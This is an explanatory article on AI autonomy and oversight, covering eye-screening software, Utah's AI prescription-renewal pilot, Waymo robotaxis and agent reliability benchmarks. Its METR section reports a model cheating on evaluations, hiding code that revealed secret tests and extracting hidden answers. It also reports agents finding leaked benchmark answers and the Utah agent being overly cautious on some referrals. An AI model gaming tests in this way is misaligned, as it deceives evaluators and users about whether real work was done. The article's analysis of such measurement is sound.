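Some of the variation comes from where each manufacturer set the cut-off, as with the apple sorter. NEC's program flags nearly everything and so misses little disease, while MONA's flags few healthy eyes but misses more disease. The cut-off can't explain all of the variation, though. EyeArt caught more disease than Eyecheckup AI and flagged about half as many healthy eyes, so it was the better program on these photographs.

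The NHS expects its human graders to catch more than 85% of the patients who need referral and to clear more than 80% of those who don't. Of the eight programs, only Remidio's met both standards at the cut-offs in the table. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the programs, because they also flag mild retinopathy, which doesn't need referral and so counts as a false alarm.

All eight programs did well on serious disease, flagging between 95.8% and 99.5% of proliferative cases. The human graders who look at the photographs first had recognised 96.4% of active proliferative cases as needing referral. Most of the cases the programs missed were mild retinopathy with damage near the centre of the retina, which human graders often disagree about too. The results for serious disease hardly differed by ethnicity, sex or local deprivation, but some programs did worse on the oldest patients. MONA's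 sensitivity for disease needing referral fell from 90% in patients under 30 to 76% in those aged 75 or more. Human graders also did worse on older patients, probably because cataracts and small pupils make the photographs less clear.

Rudnicka and colleagues had no commercial interest in the programs and named each one in their published results, which makes their study better evidence than a manufacturer's own trial. However, 17 of the 25 manufacturers did not take part, and some may have expected poor results. The human grades used for comparison are also imperfect, because a more experienced grader rechecked only a tenth of the photographs that the first grader had judged free of disease.

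The researchers suggest that a program look at the photographs first and that people grade only the cases it flags. This would cut the human workload by 26% to 77%, depending on the program. Scotland introduced automated sorting of this kind in 2011. Such a program acts on its own for the patients it clears, although in an evaluation of an earlier English scheme, people rechecked a random tenth of the negative results. Some breast screening trials divide the work between software and radiologists in a similar way.

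### When the photograph is the problem

The accuracy figures above cover only the photographs that staff managed to take. English screening staff photograph eyes all day and use drops to widen patients' pupils, which makes the photographs clearer. A clinic where an assistant takes the photographs between other jobs may succeed less often.

In Thailand, Google's software was as accurate as retina specialists in a study at several sites in the national screening programme. It gave results while the patient was still there, but it rejected between 8% and 39% of the images as too poor to use, depending on the site, *Retinal Physician* reports. Poor lighting, weak internet connections and disruption to the clinics' routines also caused problems.

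Hunfeld, Tayar and Paul (2026) tested the FDA-authorised system IDx-DR on 875 patients with diabetes in Germany. Trained assistants took the photographs. Without widening the pupils, they got no image from 10.5% of the patients, and the software could not analyse 26.1%. Whether it worked depended on the camera operator and on the patient's pupil size, age and eyesight. When the photographs were good, the software detected severe retinopathy with a sensitivity of 94.4% and a specificity of 90.5%. Its grade matched the eye doctors' exactly in 54.2% of these cases and was milder than theirs in 4.8%, so when it disagreed with them, it usually rated the disease as more severe.

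In the earlier example, 171 of 1,000 patients had to see a specialist when every photograph was usable. If the software can't analyse the photographs of 261 patients, and the usual error rates apply to the other 739, it flags about 126 of the 739. The 261 also need to see a specialist, so the total rises to about 387, more than twice as many, although the software is no less accurate on the photographs it can analyse. In a region with few eye doctors, the extra referrals could determine whether the scheme is worth running.

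Rejecting a bad photograph is at least the safe response, but the English data suggest that programs differ a great deal in how often they do it. Human graders judged about 5,600 of the London visits ungradable. Rudnicka and colleagues report each program's sensitivity with and without those visits, and from these figures we can calculate that EyeArt passed about 96% of them back to people and MONA only about 36%. Some of the remaining photographs may have been readable to the software even though people couldn't grade them. If not, patients would have received an all-clear based on a photograph that didn't show enough of the eye to justify it.

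A clinic can fix some of these problems with training, better lighting or eye drops, but those fixes take staff and time, which a manufacturer's accuracy figure doesn't reflect.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

The eye software answers one narrow question about a photograph. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewal requests, asking patients about their health and checking for drug interactions.

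Normally only licensed prescribers can renew a prescription, and many patients find them hard to reach or afford. Doctors who renew by email usually do so unpaid. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, considers the problem real and Utah's pilot of AI renewals worth serious analysis. She explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company Doctronic as long as it follows a contract with safety and privacy rules.

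The contract limits the agent to 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed. It may not issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. It may renew about 190 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic left out all injectable drugs for safety reasons.

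The review has three phases. In the first, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. In the second, the company checks a sample of 10% of cases, and in the third it checks random samples. The system becomes autonomous in the sense used here only after the first phase, when a renewal can take effect before any doctor has approved it, though the pilot may use the word "autonomous" more broadly.

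In May, Utah published results for the first five months of its pilot. The agent recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the other 28% to a doctor, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information before deciding on the other 9%. They thought the agent was right to pass on 69% of the cases it sent to a doctor and overly cautious in the other 31%.

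When the reviewing physician asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case and usually thought the renewal was fine. For 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. The 97% looks better than it should because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had hesitated, and might have objected to some of those the first approved. The 91% is the fairer figure, but it still isn't an error rate, since asking for a laboratory result is different from finding a renewal dangerous, and two doctors working without an AI would also sometimes disagree.

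The physicians who reviewed the agent's work worked for Doctronic, the company that sells it. They judged each renewal from the information the agent had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a side effect and the agent didn't ask about it, the reviewer would probably miss it too. The reviewers may also have been inclined to accept a recommendation already on the screen, a tendency known as automation bias.

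*Fierce Healthcare* describes the sample as small, which matters most for rare harms. At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's own analyses, which the office summarised, rated the risk from disagreements between the agent and the doctors as minor to moderate at most. If something hasn't happened in n cases, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. For instance, if 500 renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as one in 170, far too high for a service that renewed prescriptions for a whole state. Doctors were also checking every case, so the count would not include any harm they prevented.

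Testers the state describes as a third party also tried to misuse the system and found possible weaknesses. The office considers harm to typical users unlikely and says fixed limits in the system prevent it from dispensing controlled substances.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which learned of the agreement only after the launch, asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. It argued that a renewal is a medical decision because someone has to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. The state replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation, and it has since set up a joint working group with the board. According to *TechTarget*, Mello worries that the contract leaves it unclear how far Doctronic would be accountable for an injury, and that vendors may be able to change a system substantially after its approval without the same scrutiny. Doctronic's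 co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said that the company can tune the agent to approve more renewals, given how many of its refusals the doctors found too cautious, but the five-month figures would not describe the agent after such a change.

After about seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, and a doctor had to authorise every renewal. The state had begun an independent review of the company's figures.

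## Have driverless taxis taken over driving?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs taxis that turn, brake and merge with no one at the wheel. Unlike Utah's prescription agent, they act without anyone's approval. The service runs in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, and in December it opened the service to teenagers in six more cities.

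In parts of some cities, software has taken over the driving. People still decide where the cars may go, respond to the cars' requests for guidance and sometimes retrieve them.

### Where the cars may go

Waymo's Level 4 cars work only inside an operating domain. Before Waymo starts in a new place, its staff map the streets and specialist drivers test the cars from behind the wheel, as in its German launch (AFP, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). Waymo then expands the service in defined zones. In October 2026, Lambert reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that it had added coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within a week.

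A map gives the software the positions of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights in advance, which is useful because they seldom move. However, it can't show that a road crew closed a lane an hour ago.

The company can also make the domain smaller. In May 2026 Waymo issued a recall because, on faster roads, a car might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). (In a recall like this, the company reports a safety defect to the regulator and usually fixes it by updating the software in every car.) NHTSA notes that, as a stopgap, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the maps. These changes kept the cars away from floods but did not improve how the software handles them.

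### Helpers who advise but don't steer

When a scene is unclear to the software, the car can send a question to a person in a remote office. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these helpers answer specific requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and that the software can use or reject their answers. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds to a centre abroad. In February 2026, about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

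Whether 70 people can be said to run a driverless fleet depends on how often the cars request help from them. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies how often this happens, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

The staffing figure sets only a loose upper limit on how often the cars ask for help. Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 miles each hour across the fleet. If each request took two minutes and the helpers never paused, 70 people could answer 2,100 requests an hour, or one for every 11 miles. The real rate may be far lower because a well-run service keeps spare staff, and outsiders can't tell whether a car asks for help every 20 miles or every 2,000.

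Markey argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. Waymo replies that an independent audit found its cars autonomous by industry standards. In the sense used here, a car that stops and waits for an answer leaves one decision to a person and drives the rest of the trip autonomously. The companies withhold figures on how often their cars get this help, which would show how much of the driving is not autonomous.

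Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Amazon's Zoox told Markey that its remote staff only guide the car, which would not act on unsafe or outdated guidance. Tesla, Zoox and others are expanding, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) calls Waymo the virtually undisputed leader.

A small team can serve a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. One Saturday in December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut the power to more than 137,000 customers and put out the traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to stop and take turns at junctions where the lights were out, but many simply stood still, and the team helping them couldn't keep up. That day the cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times, and people had to remove about 60 of them from the road. One car held up an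 ambulance for 40 minutes. These details come from GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation based on city records.

### The crash record

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human at the wheel up to the end of March. By the company's own comparison, they had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo's newest release runs to the end of June and covers 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table shows crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

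| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The percentage reduction in serious crashes is based on very few events. Waymo puts the reduction at 55 crashes, so its cars must have had about three where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of three is consistent with an average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%, which is large even at the low end.

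To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers use police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the counties where the company operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so the researchers weight each district by how much Waymo drives there. They also correct for unreported crashes because, according to NHTSA, the police never hear of about 32% of crashes with injuries, whereas Waymo has to report all of its own.

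The correction applies only to the row for any reported injury. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

Each Waymo in a crash counts as one crashed vehicle, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles per mile among human drivers. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles in 200 miles. Comparing Waymo's figure with human drivers' crashes per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

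The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Being safer than that mix benefits a city, but it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to make that comparison. A study with the insurer Swiss Re, which was still under peer review according to Waymo, partly addresses this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

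Critics can fairly object that Waymo supplies both the crash reports and the analysis. But federal rules require the reports, anyone can download the data, and the methods have been peer reviewed. Carol Flannagan, a road safety researcher at the University of Michigan, said that the consistent results across cities support the conclusions. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, even though accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

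The record covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. It also counts only crashes, so it would not include a car illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone.

### How many miles would prove it?

Traffic deaths are so rare that even a very large mileage is weak evidence about how often they happen. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous, the chance that it would cover n miles without a death would be about e^(−1.09n/100,000,000). To claim with 95% confidence that the car is safer, a company has to drive without a death until that chance falls to 5%. The exponent is then about −3, so n is about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this calculation in 2016. It is the 3/n rule from the Utah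 pilot, applied to miles.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come close to that figure, but the figure assumes no deaths. A single fatal crash, even one that another driver caused, raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category, and says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically sound claim about them.

Showing an improvement takes far less driving for more frequent events. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so 14 million driverless miles without one would be enough. Waymo's fleet drives that far in less than a month.

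The difference matters because the software keeps changing. Many versions drove the 271.3 million miles, so the total is not, strictly speaking, a record of any one of them. A version in use for a month can build up a useful record on injuries but not on deaths. Waymo therefore relies on simulation and internal reviews to approve each release, and the crash record serves as a later check on whether those reviews work.

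### School buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside approached such a bus in Austin from the opposite direction and passed it while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident.

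The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then sent remote helpers a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. A helper in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash.

The software responded correctly at first, then changed its response on a human helper's advice. All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but this case shows that it doesn't always. His office suggests that the helper may have lacked a US driving licence or received stale images. About half of Waymo's helpers work overseas and need only a local licence, but this one was in Michigan, so distance probably doesn't explain the bad advice.

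In other cases the software was at fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo cars that had stopped or were about to stop for a school bus would drive on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo finished updating every affected car on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall in December.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether that fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved on while a student was crossing. The update didn't solve the problem, but it may have helped, since the fleet was growing and schools had started to look out for violations, which could also have raised the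 count.

Waymo says it has received no citations for this since March 2026. That is encouraging, although police issue a citation only when somebody notices and reports the car. Austin's school district had earlier asked Waymo for a simpler remedy, keeping its cars off the road while children travel to and from school, and NHTSA asked the company whether it would comply.

### Closed freeway lanes

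Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars near Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone. The same thing happened five more times on 19 April. The Washington Times (2026) reported that seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure on 18 May. Waymo stopped its freeway rides that month and recalled 3,871 cars in June.

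NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes. Sometimes the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and at other times it gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause means that a car can detect the cones and still drive between them, because the software has to rank dangers and can rank them badly.

Freeway rides resumed in the summer. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction zone on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280, a manoeuvre police call a traffic break. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes how a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which gives crews time to clear debris or an accident ahead. Hogan had never heard of a traffic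 break when he first encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The repetition seems to have weighed most in the decision. The DMV pointed out that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the ones in May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates that its cars can deal with construction zones and emergency vehicles.

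Waymo then suspended all freeway rides but kept testing on freeways with people at the wheel. It has said none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. On 19 November it filed a new recall over the closed-lane problem, and in late November it still had no permanent fix.

### A police officer's hand signal

Waymo filed another recall on the same day. It followed a crash on 8 May 2026 and concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Each recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

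A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives this account from the company's filing. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report of what is probably the same crash, in Austin, at 8 miles per hour and with no reported injuries.

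A learner driver would have stayed put, knowing that the officer was still behind the truck and that the order stood until the officer withdrew it. The software had recognized the signal correctly but apparently didn't retain it once the officer was out of sight. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash.

### Safer on average, worse at the odd thing

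These failures are compatible with the crash record because most driving is ordinary, and a driver who never makes ordinary mistakes avoids most crashes. According to Waymo, the leading causes of fatal crashes include speeding, alcohol or drugs, and distraction. Software doesn't drink or look at a phone, and its makers can hold it to the speed limit.

Suppose one mile in 10,000 contains something strange, such as a traffic break or an officer hidden by a truck. If a driverless car crashes at 5% of the human rate on ordinary miles and 100 times the human rate on strange ones, its overall rate is 0.9999 × 5% + 0.0001 × 10,000%, or about 6% of the human rate. The company could truthfully report 94% fewer crashes than human drivers, even though anyone who watched the car on a strange mile would think it unfit to drive.

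The average is also a poor guide to where the strange miles fall. At 4 million miles a week, the invented fleet would drive 400 of them, nearly 60 a day, and the people nearby may be road workers or schoolchildren. A regulator who has to protect them can reasonably close the freeways to a fleet with an excellent average. The DMV let Waymo continue on city streets.

Strange situations are hard for the software partly because they are rare in its training data and partly because no traffic code fully covers them. Hogan thinks they are hard because driving is a social activity, in which people wave each other through and improvise when the lights fail. A new driver already has years of experience dealing with people before the first lesson. Hogan expects Waymo to work through such cases "recall by recall".

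That may prove right, and a fleet has an advantage over human learners because one good update improves every car overnight. But the cars also share mistakes. A novice who misreads a row of cones drives one car into a construction zone, whereas seven driverless taxis ended up in one on 18 May.

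## How long can AI agents work on a computer without supervision?

The best AI agents now finish many programming tasks that take a skilled person several hours, but they also fail at much shorter tasks, often enough that somebody usually has to check the result. A driverless taxi can work all day partly because its company has mapped the streets it uses, but nobody can map office work in the same way because every spreadsheet, website and customer is a little different.

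### What an agent does at each step

An ordinary program called a scaffold runs an AI agent in a loop. It sends the language model the user's request and a list of tools for tasks such as opening a file or running code. The model chooses a tool. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, and the model chooses again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on time or text.

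Suppose a shop owner asks an agent why the sales total for March is £4,000 too high. The agent opens the order file and writes a short script to add up the orders. The script crashes because some dates are in a different format. The error message goes into the agent's context, and the agent rewrites the script. The second run shows that the till recorded one batch of orders twice. The agent deletes the duplicates and saves a corrected report.

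### How errors compound

Small error rates compound over an agent's job as they do for a robot cleaning a kitchen, and the agent's job may have far more steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned of the same effect in models that plan many steps ahead.

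Agents usually repair some of their mistakes, which the calculation leaves out. The agent whose script crashed, for example, fixed it one step later. If an agent finds and fixes nine of every ten mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave an error behind, and the chance of a correct result after 100 steps rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

Programming suits agents partly because it makes many mistakes visible. Code that doesn't run produces an error message, and a test shows whether the answer is right. But a misunderstanding may produce no warning. If the shop owner meant March of last year, the agent could complete every step without an error and still hand over the wrong report.

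The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, but they tend to cluster. Suppose an agent does ten jobs of 100 steps each, and one contains a trap that leads to ten mistakes. If the other nine go smoothly, the average error rate is still 1% per step, but the agent finishes 90% of its jobs without a mistake. TinyFish's *the exponent borrows two things nobody has measured* also argues that there is no evidence for a single per-step rate to put into the formula. Researchers therefore learn more by testing agents on whole tasks.

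### Measuring tasks by how long people take

The best-known test of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in California that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model is predicted to succeed with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). For tasks without reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own trial runs. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the answers.

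METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives 80%.

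The table shows recent values, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took them from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
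| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Apr 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, on METR's current fit. But someone who wants to leave an agent alone needs it to succeed more than half the time, and the 50% and 80% horizons can rank models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon.

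For Mythos Preview, the two horizons imply that k is about 0.8. The curve then gives a 65% chance of success on an eight-hour task and 95% on a half-hour one. The task length falls steeply as the required success rate rises, to about three and a half minutes for 99%. The 99% figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

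A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, though people often mistake it for how long the agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Running times depend on the work and the software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports that the company's newest flagship model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation of response times. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes.

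An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in the first group could leave GPT-5 to do those unsupervised.

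### When the measurement breaks down

METR warns that it can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. The confidence intervals were already wide before models reached that limit. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

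Cheating is the other difficulty. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had run on its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depends on how METR counts the runs in which it cheated.

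| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for a user who wants the job done, because a program that passes the tests by reading them is of no use. But it may underrate the model's ability, since a model that found a loophole might also have been able to solve the task honestly. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

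More than one model has this problem. *Metavert* cites a METR report from May 2026 in which reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Estimates of the longest horizons therefore depend on how carefully people read the records of what the agents did.

METR's staff don't take the breakdown as a sign that progress has stopped. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, one of them guessed that agents would reach a time horizon of over 100 hours on this kind of software task by the end of 2026, if it could be measured.

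### The same task, five times

A customer who asks for a refund wants the right answer the first time, so an average success rate leaves out much of what matters. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from accuracy, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car engineering. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

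The researchers used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. People find them simple and answer more than 90% correctly. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for a simulated airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

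Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then varied the conditions in three ways. They used a language model to reword every instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, so a formal question about a city's population might end in "latest census pls". They changed the format of data and tools, for example by turning 14:00 into 2:00 PM. They also made tool calls fail at random, giving each call a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout or a server error.

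Rabanser and colleagues grouped their twelve measures into four dimensions.

*Consistency* is how similar an agent's results are when it repeats a task. For success and failure, each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome is the same every time. The researchers also compared the agents' sequences of actions and how much computing they used.

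*Robustness* is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its accuracy under normal ones, with a maximum of 1.

*Predictability* measures how well the agent's confidence matches its results. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between this confidence, as a fraction, and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that was 90% confident and failed would score 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, for that task.

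*Safety* covers how often the agent broke a rule, such as changing a booking without permission, and how much harm this could do. Another language model judged both from the records. The researchers left safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Two agents that are both right 60% of the time can need very different amounts of checking. Suppose one always solves the same six tasks out of ten, while the other solves each task in three runs out of five. The first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.04. A manager could give the first agent the six tasks it can do and leave the other four to people, but somebody would have to check the second agent's work on every task.

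### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the researchers publish their scores, shows that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate but no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

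Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to approach a task. The runs varied even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever the settings allowed it.

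Rewording the instructions reduced agents' accuracy more than broken tools did. On the tracker, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy with reworded instructions, and most kept nearly all of it when tools failed. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents handle technical failures gracefully, but the evidence for that is weaker than a 20% fault rate suggests. In the published outline, the test program itself retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only about 10% of the time, so the agent would see a failure in about 2% of its calls.

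Newer models judged their overall success rate better, but that doesn't always help a user decide which results to check. If an agent is right on 70% of its tasks and always gives a confidence of 70%, it is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its confidence which results are wrong. On GAIA, newer agents were hardly better at telling their successes from their failures, and sometimes they were worse. Safety did improve, with the newest models breaking the rules much less often. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

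The gap between accuracy and reliability partly reflects how reliability is scored. A very weak agent can be very consistent because it always fails, and a change of wording can't reduce its accuracy by much. The least accurate agent on the tracker, with 16.7% of its answers right, therefore has a reliability score of 0.69, while the most accurate, with 80.0%, has 0.85. Because weak agents already score high, reliability has less room to rise than accuracy does, and comparing their slopes on a graph can mislead.

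Rabanser and colleagues separated reliability from capability so that capability wouldn't hide other faults. They accept that a perfect agent would also be perfectly reliable, but no current agent is close to perfect. They also accept that consistency is not always good, since an agent that helps people think of ideas should not produce the same list every day.

The study also covers only two sets of tasks, with one scaffold for each, and includes only 26 customer service tasks. Before the final version, the researchers corrected a formula that had given a score of zero to every task with mixed results. They also found that agents could get the answers to GAIA, in some cases from websites that had copied them, and they blocked those routes. The newest models they tested are from spring 2026, so the results don't include GPT-6 Astra.

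The figures matter most where no person sees the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working on its own. A programmer can discard one bad suggestion in ten, but an airline that lets the agent issue refunds would have to find the one bad refund in ten after paying it.

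### From test tasks to real jobs

Test tasks are tidier than real jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers, because many of the tasks are unrealistic and the people timed doing them are a small, biased sample. METR itself lists several differences from real work, including that a program scores every task, the agent doesn't have to deal with other people or agents, and few tasks have a penalty for mistakes. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

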